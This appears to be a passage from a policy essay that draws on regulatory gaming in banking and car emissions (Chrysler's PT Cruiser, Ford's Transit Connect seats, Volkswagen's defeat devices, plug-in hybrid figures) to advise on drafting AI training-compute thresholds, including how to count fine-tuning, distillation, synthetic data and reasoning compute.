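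An authority could repeat the German comparison for AI. It could have many models tested both by their developers and by an evaluator with nothing to gain from the results, then look for a consistent gap between the two sets of results. It would be much harder to tell which set was right. Thousands of loans default every year, so researchers could check the banks' estimates against actual defaults. The disasters that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a developer could underestimate their probability for years without the error showing.

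This makes the output floor more useful for AI than for banks. A rule could let a developer's own tests reduce its duties, but only down to a minimum that depends on training compute. Some developers of safe models would then have unnecessary duties, just as some safe banks hold unnecessary capital.

The evidence on size limits applies only partly to AI. A bank can sell assets to get below a threshold on the last day of the year, but a developer can't reduce the compute that went into a finished model. It can more easily adjust the timing of its annual revenue, the other test in New York and Illinois.

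Conduits suggest that drafters of any AI rule that depends on who owns or trains a model should ask who bears the loss, or keeps control, if something goes wrong. If a developer pays a separate company to train a model but keeps the only right to use it, the risk hasn't moved. Drafters should ask about the worst case, since banks satisfied a test based on the expected loss by selling a thousandth of the assets. The answer may be harder to find than in banking, where rating agencies published reports on each conduit's guarantees, because contracts between AI companies are mostly private.

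Banking supervisors also run their own tests. The Federal Reserve's stress test uses the regulator's models to estimate the largest banks' losses, and the results help determine their capital requirements. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent and those requirements less volatile. Transparency lets outsiders find mistakes in the regulator's models, but it also helps banks choose assets on which those models project low losses. An authority that publishes the questions it uses to test AI models would face the same trade-off.

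An offence like structuring would be harder to prove against an AI developer. Few people have a good reason to make deposits at ten banks in one afternoon, but a developer can usually give a technical reason for dividing training into stages. Prosecutors would need internal messages or plans that mention the threshold. A rule that adds the stages together, as banks add up a day's deposits, would cover most of the same conduct without requiring proof of motive.

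## When a vehicle class or a laboratory test sets the tier: emissions

A car's fuel use and exhaust are easier to check than a bank's risk estimates, because anyone with the right instruments can measure them on the road. It took thousands of defaults to show that German banks' estimates were too low. Carmakers have still obtained lighter treatment for the same pollution by moving vehicles into a class with weaker limits, changing the weight or size on which a limit depends, and building cars that perform better in the laboratory than on the road.

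### A small car in the truck fleet

American fuel economy rules, which date from the 1970s, require each maker's new cars and new "light trucks" to reach separate averages in miles per gallon (mpg). Light trucks include pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles. In model year 2004 the standard was 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for light trucks.

Manufacturers classify their own vehicles in the first instance, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Ford in 1988 when the company asked about a vehicle it was planning. The agency said it does not "approve" classifications, but it did offer the opinion that Ford's vehicle appeared to be a light truck because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat floor.

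That flat-floor test was one of several ways to qualify as a light truck. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007), a vehicle also qualifies if it has an open cargo bed, temporary living quarters or room for more than ten people. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small wagon that went on sale in 2000, had none of these, but it qualified as a truck because it had a removable rear seat and a flat floor. It used less fuel than most trucks, so it raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's truck fleet, as a NHTSA spokesman explained in Mayne's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* (2006).

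Suppose a maker sells 80,000 pickups that do 20 mpg, 100,000 cars that do 27.5 and 20,000 small wagons that do 25. The law averages fuel used per mile, which gives these results:

| | Wagons count as cars | Wagons count as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Car fleet (standard 27.5 mpg) | 27.0, fails | 27.5, passes |
| Truck fleet (standard 20.7 mpg) | 20.0, fails | 20.8, passes |

The maker goes from failing both standards to meeting both, and all 200,000 vehicles burn exactly as much fuel as before.

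In 1980 Chrysler openly asked NHTSA to make sure that future compact passenger vans would count as trucks. The agency's answer probably helped to create the minivan market, according to *Fuel economy standards*, a notice that NHTSA published in December 2003. The notice describes the American fleet as "designed with the regulatory distinctions in mind" and gives some odd examples. Subaru's Baja, built on the same platform as a station wagon, counted as a truck because it had an open bed just under three and a half feet long. Volvo had sold a station wagon that counted as a car with two-wheel drive and as a truck with four-wheel drive.

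The classification lowered the standard the car had to meet without lowering its fuel use. This had the same effect as deliberately gaming the classification, even though Chrysler might have fitted the removable seat anyway, since it is useful to some owners.

NHTSA narrowed the flat-floor test in 2006 so that, from model year 2012, only vehicles with three rows of seats as standard could use it. The agency preferred this to a minimum cargo volume because it expected less gaming, since a third row costs money and leaves little headroom in a small car. In terms of the earlier inequality, it chose a feature with a high *V*. Chrysler stopped making the PT Cruiser in 2010, so the new test never applied to it. Other changes to the classes took effect sooner. The models that the Department of Energy listed as likely to move from truck to car in model year 2011 had made up about 6% of sales in 2008.

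The classes are changing again under NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), a final rule signed on 25 September. In its summary, NHTSA blames earlier rules for design decisions that matched neither market demand nor families' needs. The new classes may matter less than the old ones did, because Congress cut the fine for missing the standards to zero in July 2025, so makers gain little by escaping them.

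### Rear seats that never left the port

Ford's case concerned import duty, which creates the same incentive as a risk tier. The United States charges 25% on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles, so the duty on a $20,000 van is $5,000 if it is classed as a cargo van and $500 if it is classed as a passenger vehicle.

Starting in 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, workers unbolted the second-row seats, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. Ford scrapped or recycled the seats and delivered the vans as two-seat cargo vans. It also made the seats cheaper over time. By the 2012 model, they had no headrests, fewer wires in the backrest, cheaper fabric than the front seats and bare metal in place of black paint.

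U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013) describes how customs staff in Baltimore noticed the vans while reviewing one of Ford's import declarations. The agency ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford sued and won in the trade court, which judged the van by its condition on arrival. On that view, a company may design a product to qualify for a lower duty, and what it does to the product afterwards is irrelevant.

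The Federal Circuit reversed the trade court's ruling in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). The judges held that the tariff's phrase "principally designed for the transport of persons" inherently suggests a use, so the trade court should have considered what Ford intended the vans for. Intended use decided the case, though *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, points out that the judges accepted that the van's structure favoured Ford.

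Business groups objected that importers need to know the duty before they ship, and that inquiring into intentions makes the duty harder to predict. According to its page on *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the Supreme Court to review a decision "departing from settled principles of tariff classification". The Court declined in June 2020.

Ford settled in 2024 for $365 million, without a finding of liability. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* calls the seats a sham and puts the number of vehicles in the hundreds of thousands. According to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024), about $183 million was for lost duties and $181 million was for penalties. Ford must also ask customs for a ruling before classifying certain new models over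 the next five years.

A penalty about equal to the unpaid duty is a weak deterrent. If the temporary seat cost $200, Ford saved $4,300 on a $20,000 van and would owe $9,000 in duty and penalty if caught. A firm would therefore still gain on average if it expected to be caught less than 48% of the time. This estimate is rough because it ignores interest and legal fees, and because the settlement also covered claims that Ford had undervalued some vans.

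Yew and colleagues appear to have merged the Chrysler and Ford cases. In their table of precedents, Chrysler chose the distance between a "mini-cruiser's" wheels to avoid Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, then imported it as a car and tore out the seats. The official documents show that the PT Cruiser qualified through its flat floor, under NHTSA's rules, and that the discarded seats were Ford's. The difference matters for drafting because Chrysler sold the same vehicle it classified, so only a better definition could have changed the result. Ford changed its van between classification and delivery, so a rule based on the van's condition at delivery would have caught the change without any inquiry into intent.

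### Adding weight to get an easier target

Some emissions standards vary with another property of the vehicle, such as weight, so that makers of large cars don't face an impossible target. Economists call this attribute-based regulation. It lets makers comply without reducing emissions.

Japan set its fuel economy targets in steps based on vehicle weight. Suppose cars below 1,300 kg must travel 16 km on a litre, and cars at or above that weight must travel 14 km. A 1,290 kg car that travels 15 km on a litre fails. If its maker adds 10 kg of equipment, the car passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel and would hit other road users slightly harder in a crash.

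In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) used bunching to show that Japanese cars got heavier in response to the rules. In an earlier draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weight steps and that the added weight caused $1,500 of harm per affected car, or $700 million a year. The harm estimate depends heavily on how one values the danger that heavier cars pose to other people.

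In a 2003 notice, NHTSA considered the Japanese system and expected only "small, strategic adjustments" to cars near a boundary. It doubted that manufacturers would make a car much heavier than buyers wanted, since a design stays in production for four to eight years and the rules could change in that time. The draft estimate suggests that small adjustments can still be expensive when they affect a tenth of the market.

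Tax steps can distort car design even when they depend on fuel economy itself. The American gas guzzler tax on inefficient cars is $1,000 for a rating just under 22.5 mpg and nothing at 22.5. Raising a car from 22.3 to 22.5 mpg therefore saves $1,000 in tax but only about five gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles. Sallee and Slemrod found that makers fine-tuned cars to land just on the favourable side of such steps in the United States and Canada. R&D World reported that they did so by changing weights, tyres and aerodynamics. This isn't reclassification gaming, because the cars did improve, but the tax gave makers no reason to raise a car from 22.5 to 23 mpg.

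The United States replaced its single truck standard with a sliding scale based on "footprint", the area of the rectangle between a vehicle's wheels. Mayne gives 2011 targets of 28.6 mpg for a small Suzuki with a footprint of 40.1 square feet and 21.8 mpg for a Chevrolet pickup with 72.4. Between the two, each extra square foot lowers the target by about 0.2 mpg on average. The scale has no cutoffs, but a maker can still get an easier target by building a bigger vehicle.

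The 2003 notice describes a way to remove this incentive too. The regulator would set each maker's target from the weight or size of its fleet in a past year, so making vehicles heavier or larger afterwards would not loosen the target. But a maker that sold light cars in that year would face a tougher target than its rivals, even if they all later sold the same vehicles.

### Lawful tuning and Volkswagen's software

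From the 1990s until 2017, European regulators measured fuel use with the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes and covered 11 km, with gentle acceleration and a short burst at 120 km/h. Every carmaker knew in advance what speed the test required at each second.

Much of what carmakers did with that knowledge was legal. The car stood still for about a quarter of the test, so a system that switches off an idling engine saved more fuel in the test than on most real journeys. The rules also let them make favourable choices about the test car and the laboratory, such as using a warm room.

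Laboratory test results drifted away from real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from over a million European cars. Actual fuel use was about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017. At those rates, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 km would use 5.4 litres if it was from 2001 and nearly 7 if it was from 2017. People who record their fuel use may not be typical drivers, but that can't easily explain why the gap grew nearly fivefold.

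In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagens and a BMW, all diesels, while driving them on American roads. The Volkswagens had passed their laboratory tests, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models, it admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

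A system that switches off an idling engine still works on the road, even if it saves less fuel there than in the test. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, turned down the emission controls once the test was over. American and EU law both ban such "defeat devices", which are, broadly, features that make emission controls less effective in normal driving.

Some cases fall close to that line. Several makers programmed diesel cars to clean their exhaust fully only within a range of outdoor temperatures. They said this protected the engine, and EU law can permit such limits for that purpose. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered software that worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. It held that this was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. It also held that the exception for engine protection couldn't cover software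 that would reduce exhaust cleaning for most of the year.

### Who gained from the gap

Buyers of these cars paid for more fuel than the label promised, but many may still have gained overall. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) used Dutch drivers' fuel records to measure the gap between labeled and actual fuel use, found that gaming had increased sharply, and simulated its effects on the car market. In most of the simulations, buyers came out ahead even when they believed the label, because gaming costs makers less than real improvements and competition passes part of the saving on to buyers.

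Suppose a better engine adds €1,500 to a car's price and saves its owner €1,000 in fuel, while tuning the car for the test adds €100. The buyer of the tuned car pays €1,400 less for the car and €1,000 more for fuel, and so is €400 better off, minus any loss from choosing the wrong car because of a misleading label. That loss is small if all makers overstate by similar amounts, since the ranking of cars barely changes.

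Gaming emissions rules harms people who breathe the exhaust or live with the warmer climate. They aren't the ones buying the vehicles, so customers are a poor source of complaints about gaming. A manufacturer that pays for real improvements also loses, because rivals that don't can undercut it.

### Road tests, a new cycle and a meter in the car

The EU began to require road tests for new types of car in September 2017. The car carries a portable analyser for 90 to 120 minutes on public town, country and motorway roads. Traffic and weather vary, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the law allowed a margin above the laboratory limit. That limit is 80 milligrams per km for nitrogen oxides from diesels, and the first road limit was 2.1 times that, or 168. Later rules cut the multiple to 1.43 and then 1.1. Even the first road limit was a large improvement, since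 the ICCT had found in 2014 that modern diesels averaged about seven times the laboratory limit on the road.

Road tests cover nitrogen oxides and particles but don't set the official fuel figure. That figure comes from a laboratory test, and the EU introduced a longer and faster one, known as WLTP, in the same month. The ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption was only about 8% for German cars from 2018 but had grown to 14% by 2022, which suggests that a test becomes less accurate as it ages.

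Makers also had a reason to do badly on the new test at first, because the EU planned to set later targets as a percentage cut from their 2020 results. In 2018 the European Commission reported that makers were declaring values on average 4.5% higher than those they had measured. The EU then based the starting point on measured values instead. A drafter who sets a future threshold from today's figures should expect firms to inflate them in the same way.

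Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to record their fuel use. Makers and inspection stations collect the totals, and the European Environment Agency publishes them. In the first large set, for cars registered in 2021, petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery the owner can charge, emitted 3.5 times their official carbon dioxide figures.

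The laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid's emissions well enough in each of its two modes. The error comes from the assumed share of driving on battery power, which is used to combine the two results into the official figure. A car that emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per km on its engine averages 26 grams per km if it drives electrically for 84% of its distance, but 117 if that share is 27%.

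Those two shares come from data on 800,000 cars registered from 2021 to 2023. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analysed the data and reported in October 2025 that the official method assumed 84% electric driving when the true share was 27%. For 2023 cars, road emissions averaged 135 grams per km against an official 28, almost five times as much. The ratio had grown since 2021 mainly because the official figure fell, as larger batteries raised the assumed share. Combustion engines also ran more than expected in electric mode. A Fraunhofer Institute analysis of about a million plug-in hybrids, published in February 2026, found average fuel use of around six litres per 100 km, roughly four times the official figure.

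Regulators chose an optimistic assumption, and carmakers did not have to cheat to sell cars that benefited from it. Many of these cars went to employees whose companies paid for petrol, so the drivers had little reason to plug them in.

The EU is now correcting the assumption in two steps. For a car that can drive 60 km on its battery, the first step cuts the assumed electric share from about 80% to about 50%, for new types from January 2025 and all new cars from January 2026. The second step, already adopted, lowers the share to about 30%, for new types from January 2027 and all new cars a year later. Carmakers have lobbied against the second step. Cars sold under the old assumption keep their official figures.

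### When to trust a test

A regulator can trust a test more if the firm can't predict exactly what the test will involve. But a result that varies with traffic and weather needs a margin for error, and a court may hesitate to punish a firm for a narrow failure. The EU published the range of permitted conditions and left the particular trip open. An evaluator of AI models could likewise publish the kinds of task it sets but keep the tasks themselves secret.

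The test also has to reflect ordinary use, including how people behave. The laboratory measurements for plug-in hybrids were accurate, but the emissions figures were wrong because the EU made an optimistic assumption about how people would use the cars. Where a test needs an assumption about users, the regulator can start with a pessimistic one and give firms a better figure if their data supports it. Makers would then have a reason to collect the data quickly, whereas under the EU's assumption they benefited from delay.

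Independent testers matter because European carmakers traditionally chose and paid the companies that tested their cars, and could pick which country's authority approved the cars. The Volkswagen case began with tests by a university team that didn't depend on carmakers for contracts. Since September 2020, EU law has let the Commission run its own tests and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there.

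Those checks cover cars already on sale, which a maker can't specially prepare as it can a prototype. They also catch problems that appear only with wear or after a software update. But they protect the public only if a bad result has consequences for the product. The meters in plug-in hybrids showed the error for cars registered in 2021, but the first correction didn't reach all new cars until 2026. A drafter could shorten that delay by writing the adjustment into the rule, so that a gap above a stated size changes the official figure the following year without further negotiation.

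## Writing a compute threshold

Training compute has the same weakness as a laboratory fuel figure. It is a proxy for what the regulator cares about, here a model's capabilities, and the link between the two changes as developers find better methods. Its advantage is that it is available before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run whether a model will cross a threshold.

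Compute also predicts capability to some extent. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text, the skill that pre-training teaches. According to Erben and colleagues, compute gives only a rough idea of a model's average score across many tasks and is a poor guide to its score on any single one. Regulators can use compute to identify models that are probably among the strongest, but not to tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

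Heim and Koessler therefore proposed in 2024 that regulators use compute only as a first filter, and Kumar and Manning take the same view. A filter can tolerate some mistakes, but it stops working if the count leaves out much of the compute that makes models capable.

### Estimating the number

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of data. For each token (a short piece of text), training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to correct it. So

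**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would train the same model in 26 days.

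When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the developer choose a method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. A drafter can deal with this by applying the threshold to the top of the error range. Developers near the threshold would then have a reason to measure more carefully.

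The American state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU counts only floating-point ones. The American wording is safer because it applies whichever kind of arithmetic future chips use.

### What belongs in the count

No list of training techniques stays complete for long, so the Commission and Erben et al. each start from a general rule and then make exceptions. The Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben et al. count computation that directly changes the released model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. They would let a developer skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates how much individual techniques could weaken a threshold.

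| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts if above 15% of the original |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Counts only if tailored to the model in training | Not estimated |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Student is covered if the teacher is, or faces a line ten times lower |
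| Training behind reused parameters | Counts | Mostly counts, with shared training counted once | Line is lower for expanded models |
| Computation at the time of use | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if unusually high |

The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers or the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Later training is the easiest item to justify including in the count. If a rule counts only pre-training, a developer that shifts work to a later stage gets a more capable model with a lower count. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar problem. It apparently counted fine-tuning only for models already above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model that started just below that threshold could have gone well past it without the extra compute being counted. California's current law counts later training even for models that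 start below the threshold.

The argument against counting all fine-tuning compute is that fine-tuning is extremely common and usually adds little. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* therefore proposes ignoring fine-tuning that uses up to 15% of the original training compute. Repeated training runs of the same size differ by about 1% in how well they predict text, so an improvement has to reach about 2% to be confidently distinguished from chance. The 15% figure comes from a published scaling law, under which a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute.

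This is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it detects new skills poorly because it measures average text prediction, and a developer can choose fine-tuning data to improve one ability. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. The original developer doesn't need this allowance, since it already knows its own compute totals.

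Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, either the one being trained or another. Generating it can take a lot of compute. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing a move took about 540 times as many operations as learning from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed over 99% of the compute. Language models usually rely on synthetic data much less, though generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

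The Commission also counts the compute used to generate data that is later discarded, so if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that any other model could also learn from, because generating such data is more like building a dataset than training a model and doesn't directly change the model's parameters. They add that it would be hard to work out how much compute went into an existing dataset. That is a good reason not to count data from outsiders, but a developer can log the compute it uses to generate its own data. The Commission's exception for public data has a similar justification. A stricter version would exempt public data only if someone else generated it.

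### Distilled, merged and expanded models

Distillation is the hardest case because the most important compute went into training a different model. Suppose training a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training its student took 4 × 10²⁴. The student may be nearly as capable as the teacher, but the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

There are reasons to leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total. The teacher may belong to another company that keeps its compute secret. If one teacher has ten students, the full 5 × 10²⁵ would count toward each of them, including one small enough to run on a phone. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to work out what share of a student's ability came from the teacher.

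*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes two changes. The first covers every student whose teacher is above the threshold, which would include the phone model. The second divides the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would cover the earlier student at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP but not a phone model at 2 × 10²³. The factor of ten is rough. The paper draws on experiments in which the saving ranged from 60% of the compute to a factor of fifty, and some of its examples measure the student's size instead of its compute. It also warns that these experiments weren't designed to measure savings.

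The law could avoid choosing a factor by presuming that the student of a covered teacher is also covered until its developer shows that the student is much less capable than the teacher. The AI Act already lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission's guidelines may also cover some student models. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and mention distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. On that reading, a student that a company distills from its own model could share the teacher's class. This is hard to reconcile with excluding the teacher's compute from the student's count, and a statute should settle the question expressly.

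Developers can also build a model from the parameters of earlier ones. A rule that counts only the newest stage of training misses the compute used to produce those parameters. The simplest fix is to count all the training behind every reused parameter, but only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trains two copies of it for another 10²⁴ each, and averages their parameters. Adding the copies' full totals gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, while counting the base once gives 8 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues recommend the second method for averaged models. For a larger model that combines existing models as specialised parts, they would count only the largest part, though they concede that this could hide a lot of compute. Adding up the parts' separate training seems safer, even if it sometimes overstates what the combined model can do.

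In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that this takes 20–76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch, and suggests a European threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models. Many of those estimates come from models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT and GPT-2, so a special threshold would be hard to defend on that basis. Counting the earlier training toward the existing threshold, as the Commission does, closes most of the gap without a special one.

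### One model under three rules

The choice of rule matters most for a model that starts just below the line. Take the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier calculation and suppose that someone trains it further. The table shows three amounts of extra training under three rules:

- The cumulative rule adds everything together. The Commission applies it when the original developer does the work or pays someone to do it.
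- The 15% rule ignores later training up to that share of the original. Its inventors proposed it for the American threshold, but the table applies it to the European one.
- The one-third rule is the Commission's test for another company that modifies the model. That company becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

| Extra training (share of original) | New total | Cumulative rule | 15% rule | One-third rule |
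|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ (13%) | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Above the line | Below the line | No duties for the modifier |
| 2.7 × 10²⁴ (30%) | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | Above the line | Above the line | No duties for the modifier |
| 3.6 × 10²⁴ (40%) | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Above the line | Above the line | Modifier is a provider, apparently above the line |

In the second row, the original developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. If a different company did exactly the same training, neither company would have those duties on the basis of compute. (The result in the last cell follows from the Commission's separate rule on reused parameters. The guidelines don't discuss this exact case.)

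The Commission deliberately set the test high. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and according to its guidelines, few modifications currently reach a third. The figure is also only an indication, since the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But capabilities can improve substantially with less than a third of the original compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason using about a fifth of the base model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. A company that did the same to somebody else's model would fall below the one-third threshold.

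A drafter could keep the test for ordinary paperwork, but require anyone whose training takes the total compute over the threshold to notify the authority. This would rarely affect hobbyists, because even the smallest amount in the table costs over $1 million at the earlier estimate of $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule should also specify whether several rounds of modification are counted together. The 15% proposal adds them together, but the Commission's test doesn't mention them.

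The modifier also has to know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't find out or estimate this, the Commission sets the limit at a third of a fixed figure instead. That figure is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it doesn't. For the model in the table, the modifier's limit would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², a factor of 90, just because the original developer didn't disclose its training compute. Requiring developers to tell their customers this number would remove the problem.

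### Reasoning training and computation at the time of use

Even a complete count treats every operation as equally valuable. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article, written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, that this assumption has become much less accurate. Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have put more effort into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering.

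Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the original compute, and thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. The comparison also combines two causes, because o1 had extra training and also spends more computation on each answer. Still, R1-Zero supports the same conclusion, and its developer published far more about how it was trained. A developer just below the threshold could add reasoning training that uses 10% of the total compute, remain below the threshold, and have a model stronger than older ones well above it.

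Epoch AI also reported that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace can't have lasted long. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, it catches up within about half a year, and after that it can't grow much faster than the developer's whole compute budget. A cumulative count would include all the reasoning compute, but it wouldn't measure how much each operation adds to the model's capabilities.

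A threshold could give reasoning operations extra weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, and it probably depends on how good the base model is. A more modest rule would require developers to report compute for pre-training and later training separately. They already have the figures, and after a few years the authority would have the data to set a second threshold for later training if one proved useful.

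Computation at the time of use raises a different problem because it happens after training. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains level off except in mathematics and coding. The paper proposes converting any computation above the normal amount into its equivalent in training compute and adding it to the total, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could count as one trained with 10²⁶.

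The conversion isn't ready to be written into a statute. It varies by task, and the paper's worked example wrongly describes a ten-thousandfold increase as three orders of magnitude instead of four. The paper also notes that heavy use of computation makes every request more expensive, which limits how widely developers will offer it. This limit gives less protection against rare but dangerous uses, because someone may be willing to pay for a few very good answers.

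Erben and colleagues leave this computation out because it happens downstream of the developer. If it counted, the same model could change tier whenever a customer chose a longer thinking time. Tools such as web search and coding environments cause a similar problem, since they make a model more capable without further training. A better approach is to have the developer report the maximum computation it offers per request, and to test the model's capabilities at that setting and with those tools.

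### Where to put the line and how to move it

A drafter first has to decide what the threshold is for, because two reasonable aims require moving it in opposite directions. To cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown by a factor of four to five each year. It should fall if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. At the earlier estimate of a doubling in efficiency every nine months, it should fall by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years the first threshold would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second 1.6 × 10²⁴, more than a hundred times lower.

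The AI Act combines a compute threshold with a definition based on the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will change over time. The Commission can also change the threshold. An early draft of SB 1047 instead used a fixed level of performance. Besides models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This wording would have accounted for better training methods without an amendment, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and the final bill dropped it.

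That final bill also required the training to cost more than $100 million. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.35 a year. A fixed dollar amount would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold by about a third every year, even if no one chose to raise it.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models different thresholds would cover. The table gives their median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

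| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, though these were wide. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 fits the forecast for the end of 2025. Including its 22 uncertain cases would raise the count to 55. The handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that Crowell & Moring counted in 2026 looks low against a forecast of 12 to 38. This could mean that growth has slowed, but leading developers publish little about their compute, so outside counts probably miss some models. The Commission should have a better count, because developers have to notify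 it.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that the authority can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On the median forecast for the end of 2026, this would cut the number of models covered from 77 to 24. They argue that the current threshold of 10²⁵ covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold. This argument depends on the Commission finding such models, but with a higher threshold it would receive fewer notifications and so know less about the models it might designate.

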